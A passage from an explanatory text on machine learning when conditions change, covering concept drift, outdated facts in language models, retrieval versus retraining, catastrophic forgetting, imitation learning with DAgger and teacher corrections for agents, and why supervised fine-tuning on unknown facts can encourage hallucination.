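| Examples in the window | Error from too few examples | Error from outdated examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 1% | 26% |
| 500 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 25% | 26% |

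The best window is $n = \sqrt{2d/\Delta} = 1{,}000$ examples, which gives an error of $\sqrt{2d\Delta} = 10\%$. A developer with 5,000 examples would therefore get a lower error by training on only the most recent 1,000. Solving for the drift rate gives $\Delta = \varepsilon^2/(2d)$, so the error can fall to 5% only if the concept drifts a quarter as fast.

In practice nobody knows $\Delta$. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a learner can do nearly as well without knowing it, by finding the longest run of recent examples that a single rule fits with few mistakes. This method has the same purpose as FLORA's adjustable window, but comes with a guarantee.

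### How quickly models go out of date

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested whether models that predict numbers become less accurate with age. They trained four standard kinds of model on one year of data at a time, using 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. Errors grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for a year and then got much worse, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

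Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data alone can't explain ageing. The contrast between the two models supports this conclusion, since both were given the same data. However, they selected datasets without major drift by checking for abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, so its relation to the inputs could still have changed gradually.

Computer security provides a more recent measurement. Malware often contacts its operators through domain names that an algorithm generates in large numbers, so blocking one name achieves little. Lee, Jung and Jeong (*DRIFT*, 2026) collected such names and legitimate ones from 2017 to 2025. They trained three existing detectors, each time on three million names from a single year, and tested them on later years. All three missed more malicious names as the gap between the training and test years grew, and even detectors trained on data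 from 2023 deteriorated within a year or two.

Lee and colleagues also trained detectors on all the names from 2017 to 2019. One of the existing detectors missed 7.0% of malicious names in 2020 and 10.6% in 2025, while its false alarms rose from 2.3% to 7.1% of legitimate names. Their new detector, also called DRIFT, first learns the structure of domain names without labels. It missed 4.0% in 2020 and 6.7% in 2025, but its false alarms rose from 3.3% to 9.7%.

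Much of this looks like a change in the inputs, though the researchers describe all of it as concept drift. Of the 148 families of malicious names in the study, 83 appear only in the test years. DRIFT missed 14% of the names from these new families, compared with 5% of malicious names overall. Most of the old labels were still correct, but the detectors hadn't been trained on the new patterns, which included new fashions in naming legitimate websites.

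### Outdated facts in language models

A language model learns who leads a country from documents written before its training cutoff. If nearly all of them name the same prime minister, the model must give that name with high confidence to achieve a low log loss. Its confidence stays just as high when a successor takes office. Putting today's date in the system prompt may show the model that its information is old, but it doesn't supply the new name.

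*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether anything inside a model distinguishes facts that have changed since its cutoff from facts that haven't. The researchers built 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and company owners from dated records in Wikidata, a public database. They counted a fact as changed if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026.

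Elbadry and colleagues scored each detection method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. Methods based on a model's confidence, its consistency or internal signs of truthfulness scored between 0.49 and 0.56. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, scored between 0.80 and 0.93 across six models. They tested the probe on facts absent from its training data and used only questions about years after the cutoff, so that it couldn't rely on the year in the question.

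A model can't contain a record of events after its training, so the probe may instead detect signs that a change was likely, such as an officeholder nearing the end of a term. It still helps a system decide which answers to look up. In a simulation where the system could check only 20% of its answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated facts. A baseline based on how often such facts change found 49%, and one based on the model's uncertainty about the first token found 45%.

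The six models have cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models. Any model that answers from its training data alone will still repeat facts that have changed since its cutoff.

### Retrieving current documents or training on them

A developer can give a model new facts by retrieving a current document for each question or by training the model on them. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after their model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained. They asked both direct questions about an article and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

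| Method | Direct questions with every detail right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieval of the correct article | 91% | 100% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

In self-distillation, the model first writes its own answer to a question. A copy of the model then receives the article and a worked answer as extra input, and computes how likely each next token is. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so that the model learns to answer as if it had been given the article.

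Continued pretraining did poorly partly because the collection of articles was small, at about 200,000 tokens. More varied text can help. *PASTA* (2026) reports that training on paraphrased news articles, as part of a larger procedure, raised accuracy on new facts from 0.02 to as much as 0.82. But gains from ordinary web text can be small. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), training on newer web pages improved answers about events after the cutoff in five of six models, by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1.

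With retrieval, a correction takes effect as soon as somebody updates the document. But the comparison above makes retrieval look better than it would in practice, because the model always received the right article. A real system has to find the article, which may have moved. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Between October 2024 and October 2025, LangChain's documentation shrank by 67%, but a collection of ten related software projects still contained support for every key fact in the answers to 202 of the questions. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 51% to 25%, so a search limited to its pages would have missed most of those documents.

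Kuissi and colleagues took the key facts from the original answers, so their test shows that the old answers still had support in 2025, but it doesn't show that they were still the best advice. If a collection contains both old and new pages, a retrieval system can find a relevant document that is out of date. The system needs the documents' dates and a way to prefer the current version.

### Retraining and answers that arrive late

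Retrieval helps less with detecting malicious domain names, because the latest names are not yet on any list and the detector has to recognise a pattern. Lee and colleagues compared retraining a detector from scratch each year on all the data so far with updating the existing one in a single pass over the latest year's data. Updating needed far less computation and generally worked better, possibly because the latest names make up only a small part of the growing archive used for retraining.

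Both methods need fresh labels. FLORA and the theoretical bounds assume that the right answer arrives immediately after each prediction, but a lender may wait three years to find out whether a customer repays a three-year loan. In the illustrative formula, a delay of $L$ examples makes everything in the window $L$ steps older and adds $L\Delta$ to the error. With the earlier figures, a delay of 1,000 examples raises the lowest possible error with any window from 10% to 20%.

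The delay also makes changes slower to detect. FLORA shrinks its window when accuracy drops, but the lender can't measure accuracy until it knows which borrowers repaid. It could monitor the applications, which are available immediately. That would reveal a new type of customer, but not that the usual customers had become less likely to repay. Loan officers could also review a sample of recent cases and estimate which borrowers will default. Their estimates would arrive sooner than the outcomes, but might be wrong.

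### Losing old skills while learning new ones

Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually continue training the existing model on new data. The model can then lose abilities that the new data don't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions with supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy on them rose from 32% to 66%, but its average score on six older benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 53.4, and its score for following instructions fell from 74 to 35. Self-distillation reached 70% on the chemistry questions and kept the average on the older benchmarks at 64.5, but it took about 2.5 times as much computation.

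Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, had earlier compared SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, so the method needed no human feedback. When both methods had taught the new task equally well, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their old ability. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same pattern across several datasets and model families. It also reports that models trained by SFT with smaller training steps forget less but don't learn the new task as well.

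The *RL's Razor* experiments suggest a reason. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a small test case, where a network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was also even or also odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. SFT trained the network on an arbitrary choice among the correct labels, which could be far from the answers it already tended to give. Reinforcement learning started from the network's own answers and changed them only as much as needed.

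When the researchers instead chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. The forgetting therefore came from the particular answers in the dataset, and supervised learning doesn't have to cause it. In a separate experiment with a language model, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. Data generated by the model being trained is called on-policy data.

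On-policy data do not guarantee that a model will keep its skills. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a version of self-distillation in which the copy of the model receives feedback on the answer, and reported that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. On competition mathematics, the original model scored 32.7%. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% and GRPO 44.7%. After the fourth stage, SDPO's score had fallen to 34.4%, while GRPO scored above the original model in every category.

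Both methods train on the model's own answers, so the difference must come from how they use them. GRPO rewards or penalises a whole answer. SDPO adjusts the probabilities at every token, and Wang and colleagues argue that this also reinforces accidental habits of phrasing and formatting. Their result is more a warning about long sequences of tasks than a refutation of self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues used a different version, which learns from demonstrations, and their model kept its earlier skills through three tasks.

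Models can also forget during reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that models lost the ability to solve some they had solved earlier in the same training run. Replaying successful answers from earlier in the run reduced this forgetting. Replay can also happen by accident. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, most models did slightly better on questions about the period before the cutoff, which the paper attributes to older pages that web crawlers had collected again.

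Replaying old training examples makes it harder for a model to adapt to concept drift if those examples are no longer right. A model that learns new postage rates should keep its arithmetic and forget the old rates, but last year's training examples contain both. The developer has to remove the outdated examples before replaying the rest, or add dates to them so that the old rates become correct answers to questions about last year.

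### Fresh records and human judgement

Many of these remedies need no human feedback. When a government changes or a price rises, somebody records the new answer anyway, and a developer only has to retrieve it or train on it. Loan repayments also produce their own records, though slowly. The malicious names in the study by Lee and colleagues came from malware that analysts had taken apart. Recovering an algorithm took expert work, but the analysts could then list the names it would generate without judging each one. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can often supply the reward.

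When the right answer depends on human judgement, people have to judge again after it changes. If a harmless word becomes an insult, no database records the date, so moderators have to label new examples of its use. Users' reactions to a deployed model can provide some of this information, although people's preferences change too. The forum's ban on threats takes less work because the people who run the site have already made the decision. A model that reads the rules needs only the edited text, but for a classifier trained on past verdicts, the company has to collect new examples and correct old threats labelled "allowed".

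## When earlier outputs change what the right next step is

When a model drives a car, its earlier outputs affect its later inputs, whereas a verdict on a forum message or an estimate of postage doesn't change which message or parcel comes next. Earlier outputs also matter for an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Each step changes files or adds to the record of what has happened, and that record is part of the input for the next step, so the right next step depends on what the model has already done. In a conversation it also depends on the user, who may revise the request after seeing a draft, but a model's own mistakes can cause trouble even when the request stays the same.

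### Situations that experts never reach

For tasks where earlier outputs change the right next step, developers often train models to imitate an expert. This form of supervised learning is called behaviour cloning. Each input is a situation the expert reached, and the label is the action the expert took. Like a learner driver who has only watched an expert, the model gets few examples of how to recover from mistakes.

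Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show the consequences in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a model learned to steer from a human player's laps of a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Recording more laps didn't improve the model, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The trained model often ended up against an obstacle and stayed stuck there, because its data had no examples from that position.

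Every recorded label remained correct, so this isn't concept drift. Only the inputs changed, and the model's own actions caused the change.

### How mistakes compound

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the expert's situations in which the model chooses a different action, let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, and suppose that each wrong step costs at most 1. If the model got back on course immediately after every mistake, the expected cost would be about $\varepsilon T$. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost can grow with the square of the run's length instead. Their guarantee for imitation is

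$$\text{cost of model} \;\le\; \text{cost of expert} + \varepsilon T^2$$

The $T^2$ arises because the chance of at least one mistake in a run is at most $\varepsilon T$, and one mistake can lead to errors on up to $T$ steps. On some tasks the total error does grow this fast, so no proof can remove the square in general.

Suppose two models each have an error rate of $\varepsilon = 1\%$ in the situations the expert encounters. One recovers immediately from any mistake, while the other never recovers, so every step from its first mistake onwards is wrong. The chance that the second model has made no mistake by step $t$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so over $T$ steps it gets $T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon)^t$ wrong on average.

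| Steps in the run | Steps lost by a model that recovers at once | Steps lost by a model that never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 114.3 |

On held-out recordings of the expert, both models would score 99%. Only letting them act would reveal the difference.

The same thing can happen when a model generates a sequence. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item from the correct previous item, but later must use its own previous prediction. With a 1% error rate in training, his formula gives about 9.4 mistakes in a sequence of 50 items, compared with 0.5 if the mistakes didn't spread. Language models have the same problem because they train on existing text but continue from tokens they generated.

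### DAgger

If the data lack the situations that a model's mistakes produce, a developer can let the model make mistakes and ask the expert what to do next. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert performing the task and train a model on the recordings.
2. Let the model perform the task and record the situations it reaches.
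3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. Add these labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new model on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the model that performs best in a separate test.

In early rounds, the expert can take over some of the steps so that a poor model doesn't spend most of its time in situations a better one would never reach.

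Each round of DAgger is still supervised learning. The labels are the expert's actions and the loss function can stay the same, but the expert now labels situations that the model has reached. The inputs are therefore on-policy data, as are the outputs that people compare in many versions of RLHF.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the model almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with a mixture of trained models, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

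DAgger also comes with a better guarantee. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, one of the models satisfies

$$\text{cost of model} \;\le\; \text{cost of expert} + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

$\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single model of the chosen kind could achieve over all the situations collected in $N$ rounds. If the expert can always recover within five steps, $u$ is about 5. With an error rate of 1%, the middle term is 2.5 steps for a run of 50 and 5 steps for a run of 100, so doubling the length of the run only doubles the term.

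The guarantee depends on the task. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound again grows with $T^2$. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ may be higher than $\varepsilon$, because the model now has to handle awkward situations as well as the tidy ones the expert encounters. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one with a single, well-defined lowest point, and neural networks don't satisfy this assumption.

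DAgger also requires an expert to be available throughout training. This is easy if the expert is a program. A person may find it awkward to say how they would steer while the kart responds to the model's steering, and it would be dangerous to let a half-trained model drive a real car to collect examples of its mistakes.

### When demonstrations alone are enough

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound holds for a given error rate per step. In practice that rate depends on the demonstrations, and a longer demonstration contains more labelled steps. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, imitation trained with log loss can avoid any penalty for longer runs, a result discussed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025).

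A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and a developer searches a million candidate rules, one of which is the expert's. A rule that would depart from the expert at some point in at least 1% of runs has at most a $0.99^{1700}$ chance, or about 1 in 26 million, of matching 1,700 complete demonstrations. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any such rule fits all the data is below 4%. So the developer can be fairly confident that a rule that fits every demonstration will depart from the expert in fewer than 1% of runs.

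The number of steps in a run doesn't appear in this calculation, because the calculation treats each whole run as one example. Log loss suits this approach because its sum over the steps of a run equals the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. Their formula, $\varepsilon T^2$, squares the length of the run, but the error rate $\varepsilon$ falls as the runs get longer. A departure in 1% of 50-step runs corresponds to an error rate of roughly 0.02% per step, which makes $\varepsilon T^2$ only half a step. With the same 1,700 demonstrations, the error rate for 500-step runs would be about 0.002% per step.

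The calculation depends on three conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's behaviour. If none of the million rules is the expert's, there may be no rule that fits all the demonstrations.
- The same rule must apply at every step. If each of 50 steps needed its own rule, there would be a million to the power of 50 combinations, and the number of demonstrations required would grow roughly in proportion to the length of the run.
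- The total cost of a run must not grow with its length. If a run either succeeds or fails, departing from the expert in 1% of runs costs at most 1% of successes, however long the runs are. If every wrong step has its own cost, the loss can still grow in proportion to $T$, though not to its square.

When these conditions hold, a developer may do better to collect more demonstrations than to keep an expert on call.

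### Small deviations in continuous actions

The calculation counts a run as a match only if every action is identical to the expert's. This makes sense for chess moves or tokens, but not for steering angles. If the expert steers at 3.00 degrees and the model at 3.01, the run doesn't count as a match. A model that predicts a continuous quantity will differ slightly from the expert in practically every run, and its success depends on whether these differences fade or grow.

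Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a model's errors in imitating an expert can grow exponentially, even in systems that seem forgiving. In the systems they studied, the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control. The expert's actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve no randomness. For some of these systems, any model that is equally smooth and also has no randomness will make larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. If a deviation of one centimetre grew by 10% at each step, it would reach 1.2 metres after 50 steps and 138 metres after 100.

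The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable, and the demonstrations don't show which system the model is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Whichever behaviour the model learns, its small errors build up in one of the systems. A better training method can't solve this if it uses only the expert's data and produces the same simple kind of model.

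The result describes the worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways around it. Ordinary imitation is enough if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. More complex models can also help. With action chunking, a common technique in robotics, a model chooses several actions at once and carries them out without using new input. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from random values, so it can produce different actions in the same situation.

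In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, ordinary imitation with squared loss drifted further and further from the expert. A diffusion policy did better, and carrying out four or eight actions at a time improved it further, probably because the model then reacts less often to its own deviations and the system has time to settle. Applying no control eventually did better than every trained model, since this system settles by itself. But if a system is unstable without the expert, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method can rule out exponentially growing errors from demonstrations alone.

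### Corrections for language-model agents

Language models choose from a fixed set of tokens, so the result by Foster and colleagues is more relevant to them than the one about continuous actions, but its conditions are demanding. Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate the runs of a larger one, the teacher. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, point out that small models often can't reproduce a large model's reasoning, or carry out its plan even when they follow it. In those cases, the teacher's behaviour is not among the rules the student can learn.

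Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far students drift from their teacher. Their agents fixed software bugs, which can take up to 80 turns of reading files, editing code and running tests. Two students trained on runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude itself, each attempted ten problems 50 times. The researchers converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured the distance between the students' lists and the teacher's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that.

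Lauffer and colleagues collected training data for these situations by letting a student start each task and handing control to the teacher at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed all the tests, removed runs with long repetitive loops, and trained the student only on the teacher's turns.

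Before this training, a student with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Training it on another 3,000 complete runs by the teacher raised the score to 36.0%. Training it instead on a mixture of 2,000 complete runs and 961 corrected ones raised the score to 40.0%. The mixture had almost the same number of runs, but the student solved 20 more problems.

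When the researchers also trained the student on its own turns from the corrected runs, it scored only 31.8%. Training this student on complete runs of its own, even successful ones, made it much worse. The benefit therefore came from the teacher's actions in situations the student had reached. A smaller 7-billion-parameter student also gained from corrected runs, but also training it on its own turns made no difference.

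Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, followed the original algorithm more closely. At every turn, they randomly picked either the student's action or the teacher's to carry out, and they picked the teacher's less often as training went on. The teacher labeled every turn, including those where the student's action was used. The students were 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model, and the tasks again involved fixing software. The table gives the percentage solved of the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that the researchers could run.

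| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger with alternating turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn in a run, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Li and colleagues argue that this works poorly at first because a weak student soon goes wrong, so the teacher gives feedback on runs that are already hopeless. Letting the teacher take some turns keeps the early runs useful. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair because reinforcement learning used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods used over 2,300.

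To check whether DAgger also reduced drift, the researchers let the 4B student act and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to 0.126, so further training on the teacher's runs made the student less like the teacher in situations the student had reached itself. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10. DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation was still modest, at 17 or 18 of the 466 problems. On 100 problems held out from the training collection, the lead was one problem for the smaller student and three for the larger.

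### How long the teacher should stay in control

In DAgger, the expert supplies one action at a time, whereas Lauffer and colleagues let the teacher finish the task. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches while developing a 2.5-billion-parameter model meant to run on phones. All versions started from the same student and the same 12,180 attempted tasks. The table shows accuracy on a test of using software tools over several turns.

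| What the student learned from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before this training | 14.25 |
| The teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's run | 19.00 |
| The teacher's next turn after each situation | 24.88 |
| The teacher's turns from one situation to the end of the task | 30.75 |
| The same, but only if a check confirmed that the teacher had succeeded | 16.50 |

Letting the teacher finish worked best, even though the student learned from less text, with 14.8 million tokens of complete endings compared with 19.6 million tokens of single turns. A full ending shows not only how to respond to a bad situation, as a single turn does, but also what happens next and how the teacher deals with it. With complete endings, errors in running tools fell from 7.63% to 0.99% of the steps that used them, and repetition of failed actions fell from 74% to 8%.

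The poor result for verified endings is surprising because Lauffer and colleagues also kept only successful runs and still saw gains. Zhao and colleagues explain that only 37% of the endings passed their check, and that the rejected endings included many of the difficult recoveries the student had most to learn from. The check also left only about a quarter of the training tokens, so some of the drop may be due to having less data.

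Lyu and colleagues kept the teacher's role as small as possible. The student completes a task, and if the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest mistake and corrects only that step. The student then continues from there, with up to five corrections per task. If it eventually succeeds, the run becomes training data made up mostly of the student's own steps. They report that a 7-billion-parameter student came close to its 72-billion-parameter teacher on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the student with reinforcement learning after the corrections, so this result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

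They also derive a total loss that grows with $\varepsilon T$ instead of $\varepsilon T^2$, but here $\varepsilon$ is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches through its own actions. If that rate is low at every step, the total loss is low too. The hard part is making the rate low, and only experiments can show whether the corrections do so.

### Explaining what went wrong

A corrected action shows what the student should have done but not why its own choice was wrong. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding an explanation helps. The students worked as customer service agents for an airline and a shop, or searched an online store for a product that met a customer's request. A teacher, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every turn and wrote a short critique and a corrected action for each mistake.

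The researchers left the mistake in the student's input, added a message saying the action was wrong, and trained the student to produce the critique followed by the correction. They also trained versions on only the critique or only the correction. In use, the student received no critiques and didn't have to write any.

Across four students and both kinds of task, training on critiques and corrections together beat training on corrected actions alone by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Much of this average comes from a small Nemotron model in the online store, which scored 58.9% with critiques and 31.6% with corrected actions alone. In the other seven cases, the average gain was 5.6 points. Students trained only on critiques, without the corrected action, did better in all eight cases than those trained only on corrections with the mistake left in.

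In the online store, imitating the teacher made three smaller students worse. They scored between 24% and 43% before any training, but between 15% and 19% after SFT on the teacher's own runs, even though the teacher outperformed all of them. They had learned to keep searching but not when to stop, and used up their turns without buying anything. On the customer service tasks, however, imitating the teacher's runs worked slightly better than critiques for two of the three students.

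### Who has to supply the corrections

In all these studies of language-model agents, the corrections came from another model or, in one case, the same model. The studies support giving feedback on situations the learner has reached, but they don't show that the feedback has to come from people. The early game experiments don't show this either, since a human labelled the kart's situations and a planning program labelled Mario's. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could take over from the student instead, or that a model could supply its own corrections given more computing time or hints.

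The information a corrector has may matter more than which model it is. Zeng and colleagues gave their teacher information that the students didn't have, including reference solutions, the success criteria and, for customer service, the simulated customer's goals. Without this information, the three smaller students' scores on the customer service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average. With it, Gemma 4 31B improved even when it critiqued its own runs, from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the online store.

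The benchmark designers wrote this information down in advance, but in a real shop, often only the customer knows what they wanted. Zeng and colleagues suggest user feedback as another possible source of critiques.

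## When the right output cannot be written down in advance

In the studies of agents, a teacher that saw the student's situation could supply the right next step. For some tasks, however, nobody can record one right output in advance, even with all the relevant context. Many outputs may be good, but the dataset contains only one of them. The right answer may depend on what the model already knows. People may also not know what they want until they see a few attempts.

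### Many acceptable outputs

Suppose a local newspaper wants a model to summarise this notice: "The town council voted on Monday to close the Mill Road swimming pool in March, because repairs would cost too much." An annotator writes "The council will close the pool in March." A colleague might have written "The pool will shut in March", which is just as good, but the dataset contains only the annotator's version.

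The table shows the total log loss on the annotator's summary for two models that would each write something different. Each word counts as one token, and both models assign a probability close to 1 to the words not listed.

| Summary the model would write | Words in the annotator's summary with a low probability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| "The pool will shut in March" | "council" (0.1), "close" (0.3) | 3.5 |
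| "The council will close the pool in May" | "March" (0.1) | 2.3 |

The model that gives the wrong month has the lower loss because its sentence shares more words with the annotator's, but anyone who relied on that sentence would arrive in April and find the pool closed.

The loss doesn't distinguish between harmless and serious errors in a single word either. A language model computes a score $s_k$ for each possible next word $k$, then converts the scores into probabilities $\pi_k$. The slope of the log loss with respect to each score is

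$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial s_k} = \begin{cases}\pi_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the recorded word}\\ \pi_k & \text{for every other word}\end{cases}$$

Training pushes the recorded word's score up and every other word's score down in proportion to that other word's probability. Suppose the recorded word after "The council will" is "close", and a model gives "shut" and "open" a probability of 0.1 each. Training pushes both scores down equally, although "shut" means the same as "close" and "open" means the opposite.

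More summaries of the same notice would help. If half the annotators wrote "close" and half wrote "shut", the ideal model would give each word a probability of 0.5 and "open" a probability of zero. Nobody could collect every good summary of a long report, but a pretrained model has already learned that "close" and "shut" are often interchangeable, so its training data doesn't have to include every variant.

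The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg discusses this "diversity argument" against supervised learning in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He doubts that it matters much, because supervised learning works well in practice and reinforcement learning is hard to get right. But he notes that a model that can already say something one way may have difficulty with an annotator's different wording. The digit experiment in *RL's Razor* supports this concern, since training on an arbitrary choice among several correct labels made the network forget more.

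Goldberg also describes a way to use the annotator's summary without making the model copy it. The model writes its own summary, and a second model checks whether the two summaries mean the same thing and whether either contains facts missing from the other. Developers can train the second model with ordinary supervised learning, so nobody has to judge each output. This check should accept "shut" and reject "May", but it could also reject a good summary that includes a different fact, such as the cost of repairs.

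### Answers that depend on what the model knows

Some questions have one correct answer but no single label that suits every model. "Where is Benedict located?" comes from a collection of questions based on Wikidata, which gives the answer as Hubbard County. A model should give that answer if it learned it in pretraining and otherwise answer "I don't know", because any place it names will probably be wrong. The model's knowledge is therefore part of the context that determines the right label, but the annotator usually has no record of it.

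John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this problem in a lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* presents the lecture as an account of why language models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman divided hallucinations into wrong guesses and "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express uncertainty, accepts a false premise or continues an earlier mistake.

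Goldberg's note, written the same month, sets out Schulman's argument in more detail. The argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory, not requests to summarise a text or write a story. If the model has already learned the annotator's answer, training teaches it to answer from what it has learned. If it hasn't, it may simply memorise the answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. It may also learn more generally to produce plausible answers whether or not it has learned the facts.

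An annotator can't solve this by writing "I don't know" for obscure questions, because some models will know the answers and learn to withhold them. When one model is trained on another's answers, the student learns to make up answers to questions that only the teacher can answer, and to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer but the teacher doesn't.

Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning for such questions, since invented answers are usually wrong and will score badly in the long run. He wrote that the argument "provably holds" but offered no experiments. One reader objected that, in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models trained only with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than those trained further with human feedback. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model.

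### Whether new facts teach a model to guess

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. One example was the location of Benedict, which the model placed in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

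The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The table compares two of these datasets. The best stopping point is the point at which accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
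|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Known, but not reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |

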